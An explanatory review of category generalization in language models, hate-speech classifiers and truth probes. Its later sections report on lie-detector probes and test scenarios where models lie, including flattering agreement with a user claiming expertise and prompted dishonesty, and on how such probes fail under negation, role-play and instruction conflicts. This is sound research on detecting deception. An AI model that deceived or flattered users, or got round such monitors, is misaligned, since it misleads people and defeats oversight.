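Even small language models answer most plain questions about membership correctly. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models from 2025 on 16,903 questions such as "Is it true that a sparrow is a type of bird?" They scored the models by *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that a model cannot do well by favoring one answer. The model with 1.7 billion weights scored 88.5 and the one with 0.6 billion scored 78.5, compared with 46.7 for always giving the more common answer.

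Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. A model got credit for "a cat is an animal" only if it also rejected four false statements, such as "a cat is a vehicle". They compared seven text-only models with versions trained further on pictures, all from 2025 or earlier. In most pairs, both models did well and scored about the same.

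The versions trained on pictures had an advantage when the question required a further step, such as when a description mentioned a dog and the question asked about an animal. Six of the seven picture-trained models did better than their text-only partners, even though the whole test was in words. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on pictures mostly improved how the models used the category information they already had.

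Neither test gives separate accuracy figures for typical and atypical members, so we can't tell whether most of the remaining errors involve animals like penguins. The tests also used categories with fixed answers, so they don't show whether a model, like people, gives inconsistent answers on borderline items such as bookends.

*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports that whether a model was more certain about typical or atypical items depended on how it was trained. Models trained to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, such as BERT, were more certain about typical items, as people are, while models trained to predict the next word, such as GPT-2 from 2019, were more certain about atypical ones. Today's chatbots are also first trained to predict the next word, but they are far larger and get much more training afterward,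 so the result may not apply to them.

A membership question about a photograph is harder, because the model must recognize the object first. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, tested ten vision-language models on five photographs of each of 1,222 kinds of thing. For each photograph, they asked about the right label and three types of wrong label. A model got credit for a kind only if it answered correctly for all five photographs.

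| Question | LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 97.5% | 93.3% |
| Wrong label, random | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Wrong label, same broad category | 52.2% | 92.1% |
| Wrong label, something similar | 26.6% | 77.5% |

Both models' most common error was accepting the label of something similar. LLaVA-1.5 did best on correct labels partly because it answered "yes" so readily, so a membership test also needs non-members. The newer model made far fewer errors, but resemblance still caused more of them than a shared category did.

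Items can be sorted into categories using only the similarity between their representations in a language model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared two ways of doing this. The prototype method was 90.9% accurate and the exemplar method 87.5%. As with image networks, these results don't show that the model itself uses either method.

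### Extending a property

If all birds have a certain hormone, then robins and penguins both have it. But in 1998, Steven Sloman reported that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024; published at a conference in 2025), Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra tested whether language models do the same. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The invented word prevents a model from recalling the answer. They also included non-members that closely resemble the category, to separate the effect of membership from that of resemblance. The similarities below are based on which of three things people picked as the odd one out.

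| Item | Similarity to birds | Prediction from membership | Prediction from resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.95 | "Yes" | Most likely to get "yes" |
| Bee | 0.92 | "No" | More likely than the penguin |
| Penguin | 0.82 | "Yes" | Less likely than the bee |
| Cabinet | 0.08 | "No" | Least likely |

The full test had 4,032 pairs, half of them members and half non-members. The non-members were the most and least similar items from outside each category. Rodriguez and colleagues tested four small models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. For each question, they calculated

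score for "yes" = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

and counted a score above 0.5 as a "yes". The models gave the answer that membership requires for 79% to 85% of the pairs. Their scores for "yes" also rose with similarity, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. Part of that correlation is built into the test, because members resemble their category much more than the dissimilar non-members do. But similar items also got higher scores than dissimilar ones when Rodriguez and colleagues looked at members and non-members separately.

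The average score was mostly above 0.5 for members, whether or not they resembled the category, and seldom above 0.5 for non-members, although Llama 3 8B tended to extend properties to lookalikes (non-members that resemble the category). In these models, membership mostly determined the answer, and resemblance affected how certain it was. Sloman's experiments didn't include lookalikes such as bats, so they can't show whether people follow the same pattern.

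Rodriguez and colleagues also searched for the part of each network's internal activity that represents "B is a kind of A". They ran a question about birds and orchids, replaced the activity in that part with activity from a question about birds and robins, and checked whether the answer changed from "no" to "yes". Over many swaps, the answer matched what membership predicts 80% to 85% of the time. The figure fell to between 63% and 67% when they used only dissimilar members and similar non-members, so this part seems to carry information about both membership and similarity. The drop was only about 3 to 5 points when they measured similarity from text instead of people's choices, so the size of the effect depends on how similarity is measured.

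People also extend properties in the other direction, from a member to its whole category, and do so more readily if the member is typical. Misra and colleagues tested this in the older models by measuring the probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". After they corrected for the models' tendency to repeat a phrase, the correlation between this probability and the member's typicality was 0.27 to 0.45. Model size made almost no difference to this correlation, although larger models agreed with people more closely when completing sentences like "A robin is a bird".

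### "All bears", "some bears" and "bears"

The wording of a statement affects how readily people apply a property to other members of a category. "All bears have the T9 hormone" covers every bear, while "some bears" leaves any particular bear in doubt. "Bears have the T9 hormone" is a *generic*, a statement about a kind that can be true despite exceptions, as "birds fly" is true despite penguins. In 2002, Susan Gelman and two colleagues found that adults and children aged four and over were most likely to extend a property to a new animal after "all", less likely after a generic, and least likely after "some".

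Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated this experiment with ten vision-language models. As in the original study, they first tested whether the models interpreted "all" and "some" correctly. Several models tended to wrongly answer "no" when asked whether all the objects had a property. Only the 4-billion- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, from 2025, scored nearly perfectly on these tests.

Both models showed the same order as people, with "all" above the generic and the generic above "some". The order held for 50 kinds of living thing and 50 kinds of object, whether the question came with a photograph or only mentioned "my bear". The models' middle layers also grouped the statements by meaning, so "every bear" was close to "all bears" and "certain bears" was close to "some bears".

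The results show that these models allow for exceptions to generics, but not which members the models treat as exceptions. Padmanabhan and colleagues used only kinds that both models had identified correctly in every photograph, and didn't compare typical bears with atypical ones.

Models also distinguish properties that come with being a certain kind of thing, such as dogs having four legs, from those that are merely common, such as barns being red. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) collected ratings from twelve models, including OLMo 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All twelve rated the first type of property as more characteristic. Nine models' ratings put seven types of generic statement in the same order as people's ratings did.

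### Applying a label learned only from text

A language model trained on text describing crows as birds might use this information to label a photograph. Xu and colleagues tested this by joining a language model to an image network trained on pictures without any words. They trained only a small network connecting the two, called a projector, which turns picture features into a form the language model can process.

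The training questions asked about 1,216 narrow kinds, as in "Is there a koala in this image?" These kinds belonged to 53 broader categories, including "bird", "animal", "vegetable" and "tool". Xu and colleagues withheld some or all of the broader labels from the projector's training in different versions of the experiment. In the most extreme version, they withheld all 53, then asked the model whether new photographs showed a bird, an animal and so on.

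The system had trained on pictures of every kind in the test but never on the broader label, so only text could have connected the kinds to the label. In the tests on image classifiers, by contrast, the networks had trained on the label "bird" but had not seen kiwis.

The models still applied the withheld labels much better than chance. When Xu and colleagues replaced the language model's trained weights with random ones, performance fell close to chance, so the information must have come from the text. Training the image network on captions as well made no significant difference.

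Xu and colleagues tested whether the models followed a fixed rule, such as "if it is a crow, it is a bird", by changing which pictures went with which names in training. Such a rule would work no matter what crows looked like. The table shows macro F1 for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, with all the broader labels withheld.

| Names in training | Example | Score on withheld labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Crows called "crow" | 78.4 |
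| Exchanged within a category | Penguins called "crow" | 79.8 |
| Scattered across categories | Kayaks called "crow" | 50.0 |
| (Always the more common answer) | | 39.2 |

Calling penguins "crow" didn't hurt the score, because all the pictures labeled with birds' names still showed birds. When the pictures with those labels showed kayaks, hummus and bandages instead, the score fell to about chance. The models therefore needed things that shared a broader label to look alike, which they wouldn't have needed if they were simply applying a rule from crows to birds.

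The pictures given bird names didn't have to look like birds, however. In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues swapped names between whole categories, so that pictures of school supplies had the names of birds and vice versa. The models scored 51.5 on the withheld labels with the swapped names and 57.5 with the correct names. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 34.7. The difference between 51.5 and 57.5 was not statistically significant.

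The model thus learned the link between "crow" and "bird" from text, and similarity among the pictures allowed it to use that link. Similarity may help because a small projector tends to give similar pictures similar representations, which makes it easier to place a group of lookalikes where the language model represents birds. Across the 53 categories, scores were higher where the pictures resembled each other more, but did not measurably depend on how well the language model answered text questions about the category.

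This suggests that a model may have trouble labeling an item that looks unlike the rest of its category, even if the model can state in words that the item belongs. Xu and colleagues reported results for categories rather than individual kinds, so they didn't test this directly. They also didn't test kinds that were missing from the projector's training.

### Teaching a model an invented category

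Invented categories prevent a model from relying on what it has read. When Chan and colleagues taught nonsense names in the prompt, larger models generalized partly by rule. But the new items only recombined features already shown in the prompt, so they were not as far from the examples as a kiwi would be for a network trained on songbirds.

In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) taught models invented categories through training text instead. They first tested two existing models, Pythia from 2023 and OLMo 3 from 2025, on 199 category-feature pairs. If a model can use the fact that airplanes are fast, it should give "fast" a high probability after "Red airplanes are", a higher one after "Airplanes with strong engines are", and a much lower one after "Airplanes with broken engines are".

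The models often failed to adjust to context. In a favorable context, such as strong engines, the largest models gave the feature a higher probability than in the plain statement only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The smallest Pythia model did so 82% of the time. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize the plain statement more strongly.

Larger models did better on harmless details such as "red", passing up to 95.5% of the tests. But a model passed if the plain statement scored higher than the one with the detail, or only slightly lower. A model that did not extend "fast" to red airplanes would also pass, so the high pass rate is weak evidence that the models extend features to new members.

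Mun and colleagues tested which kinds of text help a model adjust to context. They trained a small model with 68 million weights from scratch on simple stories, adding two invented groups, the "pezzdens", who are fast, and the "valins", who are poor. Some versions of the text only repeated the general statement about a group. Others described individual members, exceptions, or circumstances that explained why a member lacked the feature. Repeating the general statement made the model less able to adjust to context, while a mixture of all these kinds of text made it more flexible.

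Variety in training also helped image classifiers, although they were trained on varied category members rather than varied statements about them. Mun and colleagues compared models with people only indirectly, using an expected order of probabilities taken from research on human categories, not from people's answers to the same sentences.

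## Do labels such as "hateful" and "false" fail in the same way?

Everyone who knows what a penguin is agrees that it is a bird, but people agree less about which posts are hateful, and sometimes about which statements are false. Developers train classifiers for both labels, to find abuse online or detect false answers from language models. These classifiers can mislabel unfamiliar kinds of hate speech or falsehood for several reasons. A classifier may apply the label only to examples that resemble its training data, or it may have learned some other feature that went with the label in training. The people who labeled the test examples may also have used the label differently from those who labeled the training examples.

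Researchers who study these labels almost never ask people how typical an example is. Their results show which kinds of hate speech or falsehood a classifier gets wrong, but not whether people consider those kinds atypical, so the comparison with people is weaker than it is for images.

### Hate speech against unfamiliar targets

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested whether a classifier that learned "hateful" from attacks on one group would recognize attacks on another. They took posts from four datasets and sorted the hateful ones into ten target groups, including women, Black people, Jews, Christians and men. For each group, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on 60% of the posts and tested it on the rest. About 30% of the posts were hateful.

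The F1 score for hateful posts was often above 70 when the training and test posts attacked the same group, and often below 40 when they attacked different groups. Labeling every post hateful would score 46. A classifier that is no worse than random guessing must miss more than 40% of the hateful posts to score below 40. Yoder and colleagues don't report the classifiers' confidence, so we can't tell whether they were also overconfident, as image classifiers are on unseen subclasses.

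The classifiers did better when the new target belonged to the same broad category as the group in the training posts, such as religion or gender and sexuality. They did especially badly when they were trained on attacks based on race or religion and tested on attacks based on gender or sexuality. The similarity hypothesis predicts this pattern, but reliance on a correlated feature would also produce it. The most distinctive words in attacks on each group were mostly names and slurs for that group, along with stereotypes such as "terrorist" for Muslims and Arabs. The non-hateful training posts were about the same group or no particular group, so a word for the group may have been a good clue that a post was hateful. A classifier that relied on slurs against women would find few of them in attacks on Jews.

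Learning "hateful" from attacks on a single group is also an extreme case, like learning "bird" from a single species. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) found a related problem among groups that were in the training data. Detection was harder for those with fewer posts, and one detector did particularly badly on attacks on gay men and Black women.

A group or slur missing from the hate-speech training data may still be familiar to the language model from its earlier training. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) warns that tests which ignore this overestimate how well the models generalize. Even so, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes progress on unfamiliar kinds of hate speech as limited. However, its own model, trained on instructions for many hate-speech tasks, could transfer some of what it learned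 between tasks.

### Atypical targets and different definitions

Yoder and colleagues come closest to testing typicality. They compare attacks on marginalized groups with attacks on socially dominant ones, such as men, white people and Christians. They describe attacks on dominant groups as less prototypical hate speech, and note that annotators of one dataset rated these attacks less severe.

This difference affected the classifiers less than the difference between race, religion and gender. Removing attacks on dominant groups from the data improved results on two of seven datasets, but so did removing attacks on other groups that were about equally common, so there is little sign that attacks on dominant groups in particular were confusing the classifiers. These results suggest that typicality isn't the main cause of the failures, though severity is only a rough substitute for typicality.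 The classifier trained on attacks on marginalized groups also had attacks based on race, religion and gender in its training data, so attacks on white people, Christians and men were closely similar to some of its training examples.

Disagreement about the label is a more serious problem for hate speech than for birds. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), only some definitions mention that hate speech can be implicit, and only some mention its possible consequences. When researchers gave language models more detailed definitions in the prompt, the models sometimes missed less hate speech and sometimes raised fewer false alarms.

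A classifier can therefore lose accuracy on a new dataset just because its annotators followed a different definition. Differing definitions probably don't explain the large drops between target groups, because Yoder and colleagues took equal numbers of hateful posts from each of the four datasets for every group. Annotators could still have applied the same definition more strictly to some groups than to others.

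### Truth probes and the word "not"

To separate true statements from false ones, researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. The model reads a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the probe receives the list of numbers, *h*, that one of the model's layers produces near the end of the statement. A linear probe then computes

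P(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

where *w* is a list of learned weights and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Researchers call *w* a *truth direction*. The language model may have read about every kind of statement, but the probe learns the label "true" only from the statements in its own training set.

Negated statements are a useful test because the similarity and whole-category hypotheses make opposite predictions about them. "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" closely resembles a true statement, so a probe that relies on similarity should label it true.

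In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30B, a 2023 language model. The table gives the range of the probes' accuracy across three layers.

| Subject of the test statements | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% to 83% | 37% to 41% | 53% to 60% |
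| Companies | 72% to 77% | 43% to 56% | 57% to 63% |

In the first two columns, the probes had trained only on ordinary statements about other subjects. They handled a new subject fairly well but tended to reverse true and false on negated statements. The broader training added the ordinary versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject, yet accuracy remained low. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that matches it in ordinary statements. For example, a probe that detected whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together would get negated statements wrong.

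Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal by two truth directions, one that works for all statements and one that flips when a statement is negated. In a simplified form, a probe's score is

score = *a* × truth + *b* × truth × polarity

Suppose a probe scores each statement as *a* × truth + *b* × truth × polarity, where truth is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on ordinary statements might learn *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. It would then give true ordinary statements a score of 3 and false ones −3, but true negated statements would get −1 and false ones 1. Nothing in its training data shows that *b* should be 0.

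A probe trained on both kinds of statement can separate the two directions. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, this method was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on 52 scenarios in which a language model might lie, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe on those scenarios. On this account, the early failure came from a correlated feature, and more varied training data could prevent that failure.

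### Is the probe or the language model at fault?

Later studies mostly report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the negation failure to the language model. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six subjects and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred for none of the subjects with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

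Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute the failure to the probe instead, because a probe trained on negated statements separated true from false about as well as one trained on ordinary statements. The two findings are compatible. A weaker model may represent truth along one direction for ordinary statements and another for negated ones, so a probe trained on one kind fails on the other.

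Whether a probe handles negated statements also depends on its layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on ordinary statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on ordinary statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, where the two truth directions are about equally strong. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so an early layer can't explain their result, but the age of their model may.

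Haller and colleagues also trained and tested new probes on statements they had altered by adding typos, reordering the words like Yoda in *Star Wars*, or translating them. Even with these probes, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the wording became less predictable to the language model, so better probes may not solve the problem. Translation made them even harder to separate than its effect on predictability would suggest, so unfamiliar wording is only part of the explanation.

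### Other unfamiliar kinds of truth

Some changes to a statement are larger than negation. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on the locations of single cities failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore contained some information about the right answer that the other two probes could not use. Longer lists also make the statements longer, which may have contributed to the failure.

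A probe trained on a narrow dataset can also learn that dataset's peculiarities. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, beat simpler methods by nearly 20 points on new questions from the same collection, but its accuracy was close to 50% on eight other datasets.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer. The study used statements that were true by definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics, and a probe trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the language model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements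 went against the instruction. One probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists, but training on a narrow set of statements doesn't reliably find it.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from how closely two probes' directions matched (R² = 0.98). Their measure of a match is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another that ranks the statements in the same way will also do well. The result therefore describes the pattern of failures but doesn't explain it, and it doesn't support the similarity hypothesis because it compares probes rather than statements.

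### Truth or following instructions?

The best evidence that probes learn a feature correlated with truth comes from tests where the two conflict. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes trained to detect likely text could identify true statements when truth and likelihood were correlated, but did worse than chance when they conflicted.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes in a similar way. They had language models answer factual questions both normally and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the instruction to play a role appeared only before the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers then put true and false answers after the same instruction.

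A separate test used pairs of answers in which the true one broke an instruction and the false one followed it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, above "[11]", which has the right brackets but is incorrect. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Main training data for the probe | Role-play, different instructions | Role-play, same instruction | Truth against instructions |
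|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three probes, all from earlier work, gave the wrong answer in square brackets a higher score than the correct one almost every time. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe's training data so that correct answers sometimes broke an instruction, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its improvement on role-play is better evidence that the earlier probes' scores conflated truth with following instructions. Following instructions can't be the only thing conflated with truth, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect when truth conflicted with instructions,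 yet scored 0.17 on role-play with the same instruction.

Some of the remaining errors may reflect uncertainty about what "true" covers. Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" true because it is true in the story. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as false if it is true only in the world of the fictional character the model is playing. Both choices are reasonable, but a probe can satisfy both only if it detects which world a statement is about. The new probe consistently did worst when the model played fictional characters. Levinstein and Herrmann raise the broader problem that researchers can train probes only on statements they can confidently label. A probe could do well on those by detecting what is commonly believed, then fail on a true statement that few people accept.

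### How sure are the probes?

AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, so it can't show whether the probe is overconfident. Levinstein and Herrmann give one striking case of misplaced certainty. They tested a method that learns without labels from pairs of statements, each with its negation. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, its penalty is

(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)² + (the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂)²

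At one layer, the probe had learned to detect negation. It gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, but its accuracy was only 57%. The formula favors such extreme answers because the penalty is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. The probe's high confidence therefore has a different cause from an image classifier's confidence about an unseen subclass.

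In a more ordinary test, Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple factual statements, then used it to judge a language model's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were correct, but the probe accepted 80% of all answers, giving them a probability above 0.5 of being true. Based on their figures, it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raised accuracy to 64%, so the probe was useful, but it called far too many unfamiliar answers true.
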